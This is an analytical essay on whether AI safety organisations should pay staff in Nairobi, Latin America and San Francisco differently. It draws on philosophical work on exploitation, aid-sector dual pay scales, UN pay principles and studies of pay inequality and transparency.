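Grants are also short because the regional field has little money. The Brazilian researcher estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest donor to this work in Latin America, had given roughly $800,000 across a handful of grants. METR would pay a single researcher in the middle of its range about that much over two years. When one donor provides most of the money, a change in its priorities can end several jobs at once.

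Junior staff also leave because they lack senior colleagues, and raising their pay won't change that. By the same researcher's account, no university in Latin America had a research group devoted to technical AI safety in 2026, and much of the work from Buenos Aires came from weekend research sprints and workshops. A student who wants to spend four years learning from an expert must go abroad or find one online. Hiring an experienced researcher might persuade several students to stay, but at FAR.AI's midpoint of $200,000, that one salary would cover five and a half of BAISH's senior posts.

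A project with funding may still be unable to find the right people for its posts. BAISH thought this was the most likely reason its project would fail, and it had only one strong candidate in mind.

Visa rules affect who can leave, and they sometimes favour a nonprofit over a lab. Most American companies must enter an annual lottery to hire a skilled foreigner on an H-1B work visa. METR, a nonprofit, is exempt and can probably sponsor researchers without it. Anthropic also sponsors visas and retains an immigration lawyer, but it doesn't succeed for every role and candidate. An engineer from Bangalore with offers from both might choose METR because its visa is more certain, even though it offers no shares.

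Visa refusals can also make a local programme's retention look better than it is. A researcher who stays in Nairobi because they were refused a visa counts as retained, just like a colleague who turned down a job abroad. If the first researcher wanted to leave to work beside experts, higher pay may do nothing to keep them once they get a visa. Programmes could learn more by asking people who stay whether they had another offer, and people who leave what would have kept them.

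## Whether unequal pay for the same work is fair

Staff turnover can't show whether a pay gap is fair, because people may stay in a job despite having good reason to resent their pay, or leave a fairly paid job for a higher salary. Fairness depends on the standard applied, and people often appeal to conflicting standards.

### Five standards and three researchers

Three hypothetical researchers do the same work equally well for one AI safety organisation. Achieng grew up in Nairobi and works in the organisation's office there. Tom works in the same office on a two-year posting from London. Laura works remotely from San Francisco. Prices in Nairobi are 30% of those in San Francisco, close to what the IMF's figures for Kenya imply. The salaries are invented.

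Under equal money for equal work, all three get the same salary, say $100,000, because their research is worth the same to the organisation. Under equal living standards, they get salaries that buy the same things. If the target is what $100,000 buys in San Francisco, Laura gets $100,000 and the two in Nairobi get $30,000 each.

Pay by need covers a modest life plus a person's obligations. Suppose a modest life costs $60,000 a year before tax in San Francisco and $18,000 in Nairobi. Achieng, who lives in Nairobi, also pays $10,000 in school fees for her younger brothers, so she gets $28,000. Tom lives in Nairobi too and pays $17,000 for his student loan and London flat, so he gets $35,000. Laura lives in San Francisco and has no dependants or debts, so she gets $60,000.

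Market-based pay matches the salary of the best job each of them could get elsewhere, which is $40,000 for Achieng in Nairobi, $90,000 for Tom in London, and $200,000 for Laura in San Francisco.

The duty to spend donors' money where it does the most good requires the manager to get as much good research as possible out of the budget, but it does not set a pay scale. If nobody will work for less than their market offer, and Nairobi has more people like Achieng, the manager should hire three of them and do without Tom and Laura.

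| Standard | Achieng | Tom | Laura | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Equal living standards | $30,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Need | $28,000 | $35,000 | $60,000 | $123,000 |
| Market offers | $40,000 | $90,000 | $200,000 | $330,000 |
| Most good per dollar | $40,000 | Local hire at $40,000 | Local hire at $40,000 | $120,000 |

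Living costs can explain why Laura is paid more than Achieng, but not why Tom is, since he and Achieng pay the same prices. To justify paying Tom more, an employer has to appeal to his commitments in London or to what he could earn there. Under market pay, his $90,000 buys what $300,000 would in San Francisco, so he lives better than Laura on less than half her salary.

This helps make sense of some advice from the aid sector. McWha-Hermann and Knipe (2026), in *Fair pay and ethical and values-driven consultancy*, recommend basing pay on the role and the person's contribution rather than on location or origin. They also recommend that pay respond to the cost of living, which seems to conflict with the first recommendation because living costs depend on location. The two are compatible if Achieng's pay may differ from Laura's because of living costs but may not differ from Tom's because of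 origin.

McWha-Hermann and Knipe also reject pay that depends on personal characteristics, which would rule out AIM's policy of counting dependants and debts. If pay were based on need, an only child doing Achieng's job would get $18,000, which is $10,000 less than Achieng for the same research. Defenders of need-based pay would reply that Achieng has no more left for herself than the only child does. Both points are true, and no further fact about the two researchers would settle which one matters.

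Project Fair, the university project on aid pay, drew up standards with 25 aid organisations. These call for sufficient wages in every country, careful use of donors' money and pay that does not distort the local market. A salary of $100,000 for Achieng would meet the first standard but might break the other two.

If the only goal is to get the most research for donors' money, fairness matters only when unfair pay makes people leave or work less well. A manager can instead treat fair pay as a limit on how to pursue that goal. Someone who gives to a children's hospital wants to help children, but few people would say this entitles the hospital to pay foreign-born nurses less. The second view seems more plausible for Achieng and Tom. It is harder to apply to Achieng and Laura, because people disagree about what fair pay for them would be.

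### The exploitation argument

Some critics of local pay would say that it exploits people like Achieng, which means taking unfair advantage of them. Their argument has five premises:

1. The employer benefits from Achieng's work.
2. She benefits too, because the job is better than her other options.
3. Her other options are poor. Few employers in Nairobi want her skills, and immigration rules keep her out of San Francisco.
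4. The employer pays her less because her options are poor.
5. It is unfair to use someone's poor options to pay them less.

It follows that the employer takes unfair advantage of her. The third premise is weaker in Bangalore, where several foreign firms might compete for the same engineer. Philosophers dispute the fifth premise most.

The second premise may not clear the employer. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that exploitation can benefit both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than without the sale but worse off than if the price had been fair. Achieng could likewise be glad of her job and still be paid less than she should be.

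Whether an offer is exploitative then depends on what a fair salary would be. Wertheimer proposed the price in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. Suppose the organisation is the only one in Nairobi that wants Achieng's skills, and it offers her $25,000, but she would get $40,000 if several employers were bidding. On Wertheimer's account, the $25,000 offer is exploitative, while $40,000 probably is not, even though Laura earns five times as much. He conceded that such a price may still not be just, all things considered.

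John Locke took a similar view in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a port close to famine than in a port with plenty, but that it would be unjust to charge a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100. By analogy, an employer may pay Nairobi rates in Nairobi but may not offer Achieng less because her last employer has closed and her rent is due. A fixed pay scale prevents this because it sets the salary before anyone knows how desperate the candidate is.

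Both views accept the local market as the benchmark, but critics may reply that the whole problem is that Achieng is confined to that market. Hillel Steiner argues that an employer exploits a worker if an earlier injustice, committed by anyone, lets the employer gain more and leaves the worker with less. Someone who thinks rich countries' immigration rules are unjust could therefore conclude that Achieng is exploited even at $40,000.

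Matt Zwolinski, another philosopher, objects that people can profit from an injustice without exploiting its victim. His example is a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. A safety group did not write the visa rules, just as the builder did not start the fire. But the builder charges the victim what he charges everyone else, while the safety group pays Achieng less than it pays Laura.

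Other philosophers, including Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder, connect exploitation with basic needs. In their view, an employer that profits from someone whose basic needs are unmet should at least ensure the deal meets them. This sets a minimum salary but is little help in judging pay gaps above it. Achieng's $40,000 is well above what she needs, so by this standard the employer does not exploit her, however much Laura is paid.

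### Is a low salary worse than no job?

Zwolinski also defends a more general reply, known as the non-worseness claim. Achieng's employer offers her a job she prefers to every alternative, while an organisation in San Francisco that hires nobody in Kenya does nothing for her. Few people blame the San Francisco organisation for her low income. If her employer was free not to hire her, she agreed to the terms and nobody else was harmed, it is hard to see how it has behaved worse than the organisation that did nothing.

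The economist Joan Robinson thought workers suffered far more when no capitalist wanted to exploit them than when one did. Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a blog on political philosophy, quotes her with approval and adds that the comparison may mean either that exploitation is less bad than people think or that neglect is worse.

Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, an article mainly about sweatshops, notes that Wertheimer himself rejected it. Even if the claim is true, it only compares a low salary with no job. Once the organisation has an office in Nairobi, it may be choosing between paying Achieng $40,000 and paying her $60,000. The fact that some organisations would have paid her nothing does not show that $40,000 is fair.

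The claim is stronger against rules that would stop the organisation from hiring in Kenya at all. If a funder required San Francisco pay everywhere to protect workers like Achieng from exploitation, a manager might decide to hire only in San Francisco, and Achieng would lose a job she wanted.

Achieng's consent also matters. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people in many standard examples of exploitation have validly consented, and that if valid consent makes a deal permissible, those deals are not wrong. Her consent would better justify the pay gap if she knew what Tom and Laura earn, so a contract that forbids staff to discuss pay weakens this defence.

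### An employer that keeps no profit

A charity has no owners to keep what it saves on Achieng's salary, but the first premise can still hold because someone else can benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the complaint that hospitals exploit medical interns by giving them long hours for low pay. Either the hospital or its patients could gain from this, and the interns would have the same complaint either way.

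For a charity, it matters how the savings are spent. Suppose the organisation pays Achieng $40,000 instead of $100,000. If it spends most of the $60,000 it saves on a second researcher in Nairobi, the money buys more research and gives someone else a good job. If it puts the $60,000 towards Laura's $200,000, a low salary in Kenya is helping to pay a high one in California. The organisation would find it much easier to defend the first use to Achieng.

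Giving up the same percentage of pay is a bigger sacrifice for some staff than for others. Managers who say that everyone has to make sacrifices for the cause could share them this way by using the Long-Term Future Fund's 70% rule. If the market offers above came from industry, Achieng would get $28,000, Tom $63,000 and Laura $140,000. That would leave Achieng with exactly what she needs and Laura with more than twice what she needs.

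A charity also has leverage that most companies lack. If Achieng believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, she may accept a salary she would refuse from a bank. She does nothing wrong by accepting it, but the organisation's conduct is harder to defend if it pays her less because she is committed to the cause while it matches Laura's outside offers.

### Separate scales in aid work

Aid organisations have long had offices like Achieng and Tom's. Many use a dual pay scale, with one scale for international staff and another for local staff. The practice goes back to the Marshall Plan, the American programme that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War.

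The largest study of the effects of unequal pay is the ADDUP project ("Are Development Discrepancies Undermining Performance?"). Its researchers surveyed 1,290 professionals at 202 organisations in India, China, Malawi, Uganda, Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands (Carr, McWha and colleagues, 2010, *International–local remuneration differences across six countries*). Only 60 of the organisations did aid work. The others were businesses, government agencies and educational institutions.

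Expatriates on international pay earned 4.06 times as much as local staff on local pay, measured by what the salaries bought in the country where both groups worked. The ratio was 1.89 when the expatriates' salaries were measured by what they would buy in their home countries. Achieng would notice the larger gap whenever she saw Tom's flat, while Tom might think mainly about what his savings would be worth in London, so they could disagree about the size of the gap without either being wrong.

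These ratios come from the 95 expatriates and 624 local staff who disclosed their pay. International staff had about three more years of experience on average, which may explain a little of the gap. Qualifications explain less, since the ratio among people with master's degrees was still 4.09 in local buying power. The averages also hide large differences between countries. *Developing evidence-based alternatives to dual salary systems*, a later policy brief (McWha-Hermann, Marai and colleagues, 2021), gives a range from 2 to 1 in China to 10 to 1 in the Solomon Islands.

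Carr and colleagues asked local staff and expatriates at what ratio a pay gap became unacceptable. The most common answers in both groups were two and three. Only 40% of the people who replied gave one of those answers, though the brief presents them as a threshold that everyone shared. Tom's market salary is 2.25 times Achieng's, so many respondents would have objected to that gap and many would not.

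The survey also measured attitudes, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Attitude | Staff on local pay | Staff on international pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits are fair | 2.60 | 3.09 |
| Pay differences are demotivating | 3.05 | 2.49 |
| Thinks about leaving the job or organisation | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Thinks about leaving the country | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| Performs better than most colleagues | 3.34 | 3.36 |

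Staff on local pay were less satisfied with its fairness and thought somewhat more about quitting. These differences depended on contract type, not nationality, and some local people had international contracts. Being on the lower pay scale seems to bother people regardless of their nationality.

The policy brief goes further, claiming that dual scales increase brain drain. The averages do not support this, since the two groups thought about leaving the country equally often. People who found pay differences demotivating did think about emigrating somewhat more, but a single survey can't show whether the pay gaps made them unhappy or they minded the gaps more because they were already unhappy. Job satisfaction and engagement also predicted thoughts of quitting better than any attitude to pay did.

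Carr and colleagues had also expected high pay to cause problems, because expatriates might come to believe they deserved it and make less effort. But across the six countries, staff on international pay rated their own ability no higher than staff on local pay did. The brief reports such a difference only in Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands, where the pay ratio was about 9 to 1.

Of the 970 local staff who answered, 610 (63%) said their pay and benefits did not cover their everyday needs, compared with 70 of 286 expatriates (24%). (Project Fair later gave the figure for local staff as 80%, which does not match the original data.) These answers support setting a minimum salary based on need, even for someone who rejects every argument for equal pay.

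### What aid organisations did next

Some of the same researchers then looked for alternatives, interviewing 18 pay and personnel managers at 13 international charities for Project Fair's *Fairness in aid remuneration* (2017). Five of the charities still had dual scales, three had a single scale and five had something in between.

A single scale in this sense can still pay different salaries in different countries. The charities mostly set pay from salary data for the country where the job is, and those that brought someone in from abroad typically added an allowance for a limited time. This approach closes the pay gap within the Nairobi office but not the one between Nairobi and San Francisco. Tom would get Achieng's $40,000 plus help with his move, while Laura would still get a San Francisco salary.

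One charity used local pay for junior jobs but a single global salary for senior ones. In an AI safety organisation, a similar rule might give research leads the same pay in Nairobi and San Francisco, while office managers got local rates. It would treat Achieng, Tom and Laura equally once they were senior enough. But pay for staff in Nairobi would depend heavily on a single promotion, which would bring a very large rise.

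The managers' most common worry was that lower international pay would make recruitment harder. Charities that had already made the change reported little or no effect. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the charities rarely tracked recruitment and turnover well, particularly in their country offices. They also recruit for many jobs that several people could do, so their experience may not apply to specialised research posts. If the only two suitable candidates for a post live in London, an offer of Nairobi pay may leave it empty.

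Charities that changed pay systems did so gradually. Some protected existing salaries for 18 months while they phased out allowances. Tom's organisation could also make the change gradually, by letting him finish his posting on the old terms and putting his successor on the new ones.

### Two principles at the United Nations

The UN has kept separate rules for international and local staff, and it gives a reason for each. Under the Noblemaire principle, it pays its international professionals enough to attract people from every member state, including the one with the best-paid civil service. In practice, the UN keeps these salaries at 110 to 120% of American federal pay, according to *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage* from FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations that campaigns against cuts. An adjustment for each city then keeps buying power roughly equal.

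The UN's Flemming principle is that locally recruited staff should get the best prevailing local conditions for similar work, a higher standard than the local average. It applies to support staff and to national professional officers, who work in their own countries (FICSA's *ICSC Appointment Types and Staff Categories*).

The UN would set Tom's pay to give him the same standard of living as colleagues in New York and Geneva. It would set Achieng's to match the top end of the market, even though the two could sit side by side and do similar analysis.

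One real difference the UN can point to is that Tom may have to move to another country for his next post. But FICSA's summary of the Noblemaire principle lists a target of only 15% for the burden of living abroad, which would be $6,000 on a salary of $40,000. Most of the gap arises because the UN compares Tom's pay with that of American civil servants and Achieng's with what employers in Nairobi pay. An AI safety organisation that lets staff choose where to live can use the mobility argument only for people it posts abroad.

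Separate rules also let the pay gap between international staff and national officers change when their work has not. In July 2026, the commission that oversees UN pay postponed any change to the margin over American salaries until a study ends in 2028, but decided to freeze net pay in New York until then. According to FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026), the freeze affects the buying power of international staff everywhere. National officers' pay depends on their local market.

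### When colleagues compare pay

An experiment in India measured how a pay gap affects people's work, which surveys can't do. In *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018) studied manufacturing workers for a month. In some production units, chosen at random, everyone got the same flat daily wage. In others, workers who had been more productive at the start got a higher wage than their colleagues.

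Where workers couldn't easily see how much their colleagues produced, unequal pay reduced attendance by 18 percentage points and output by 0.45 standard deviations, a substantial drop relative to how much output normally varies. Workers on a daily wage presumably lose money by staying home, so some seem to have given up income because of the pay gap. Workers with unequal pay also became less able to cooperate, even when it was in their own interest.

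Unequal pay had no detectable effect where workers could clearly see that better-paid colleagues produced more. The pay gaps reflected real differences in past productivity whether or not workers could see them, so a justified gap may have done as much harm as an arbitrary one when workers couldn't see the justification. An earlier summary by the same economists, *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2015), reports that effort fell more when the difference in productivity was small.

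This is a warning for research organisations, where it is hard to see who contributes most. But Breza and colleagues tested pay differences based on output, and their workers accepted that someone who produced more should earn more. Their results don't show whether Achieng would accept that Laura should earn more because rent is higher in San Francisco. She has even less reason to accept a gap with Tom, who does the same work and faces the same prices.

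Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, studied what happens when people learn their colleagues' salaries. They told a random selection of University of California employees about a new website that listed everyone's pay, then surveyed both those employees and the rest. The message doubled the share of people who used the site, and most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

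After pay at the university was disclosed, employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those above the median became no more satisfied.

Card and colleagues also found that a person's pay rank mattered more than the size of the gap. If that holds in Nairobi, raising Achieng's salary from $40,000 to $60,000 may do little to make her pay feel fairer as long as she remains the lowest-paid of the three. Answers to the ADDUP survey suggest that size matters too, but they were opinions about acceptable ratios, whereas the California study measured reactions to real pay information.

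The result also depends on whom people compare themselves with. Most of the Californian employees looked at their own department. Achieng sees Tom every day and Laura only on video calls, so she may care more about Tom's pay than Laura's. If so, an organisation with a limited budget would do more good by closing the pay gap within the office than by narrowing the one between cities.

### Publishing the pay formula

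Most job advertisements in California have to include pay, so AI safety organisations that recruit there can hardly keep it secret, even if the Californian result alone might suggest doing so. Achieng can look up the pay for Laura's job in a minute, and the organisation can only decide whether she also finds an explanation for the difference.

The Indian experiment suggests that the explanation for unequal pay matters most. An advertisement that offers $90,000 to $200,000 "depending on experience and location" shows the gap without explaining it. A useful formula would state the base salary, the price index, the share of pay that the employer adjusts, and the result for each city where it has staff. Achieng could then check her own salary and calculate what she would earn if she moved.

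Publishing the formula won't help if staff reject one of the reasons in it. Carr and colleagues distinguish between the fairness of what people get, how the employer decides it, and how the employer explains the decision. A clear formula can improve the last two. But if it gives staff from London 2.25 times as much as staff from Nairobi for the same job in the same office, Achieng will understand the rule and may resent it more than before. The employer should fix such a gap before publishing the formula.

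Exceptions cause a similar problem. If Tom negotiated an extra $20,000 on top of the formula and Achieng finds out, she will have reason to doubt the rest of it. An employer that needs to match outside offers could include matching in the published rule, with a cap and a list of eligible roles. Giving What We Can does something like this with its bonus for scarce skills.

Need-based pay is harder to publish because the reasons for each salary are private. Achieng may not want her colleagues to know about her brothers' school fees. The employer can publish the policy and some invented examples, but staff will have to trust that their colleagues' salaries follow the policy. The Indian result gives some reason to worry, since workers there reacted badly to pay gaps when they couldn't check the reasons for them.

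It also helps to consult the lowest-paid staff before the pay formula is final. Under Project Fair's standards, all staff should have access to the pay policy and a clear account of how it works. McWha-Hermann and colleagues go further and warn against setting pay at headquarters without consultation, because people in different countries may define fairness differently. In workshops they describe, mostly with local staff, participants' first priority was closing the gap between groups. They also asked for more transparency, a policy of hiring locally first and more accountability for performance. Staff in Nairobi might prefer health cover or a two-year contract to a higher salary, and an employer designing a pay calculator in London wouldn't know that without asking them.
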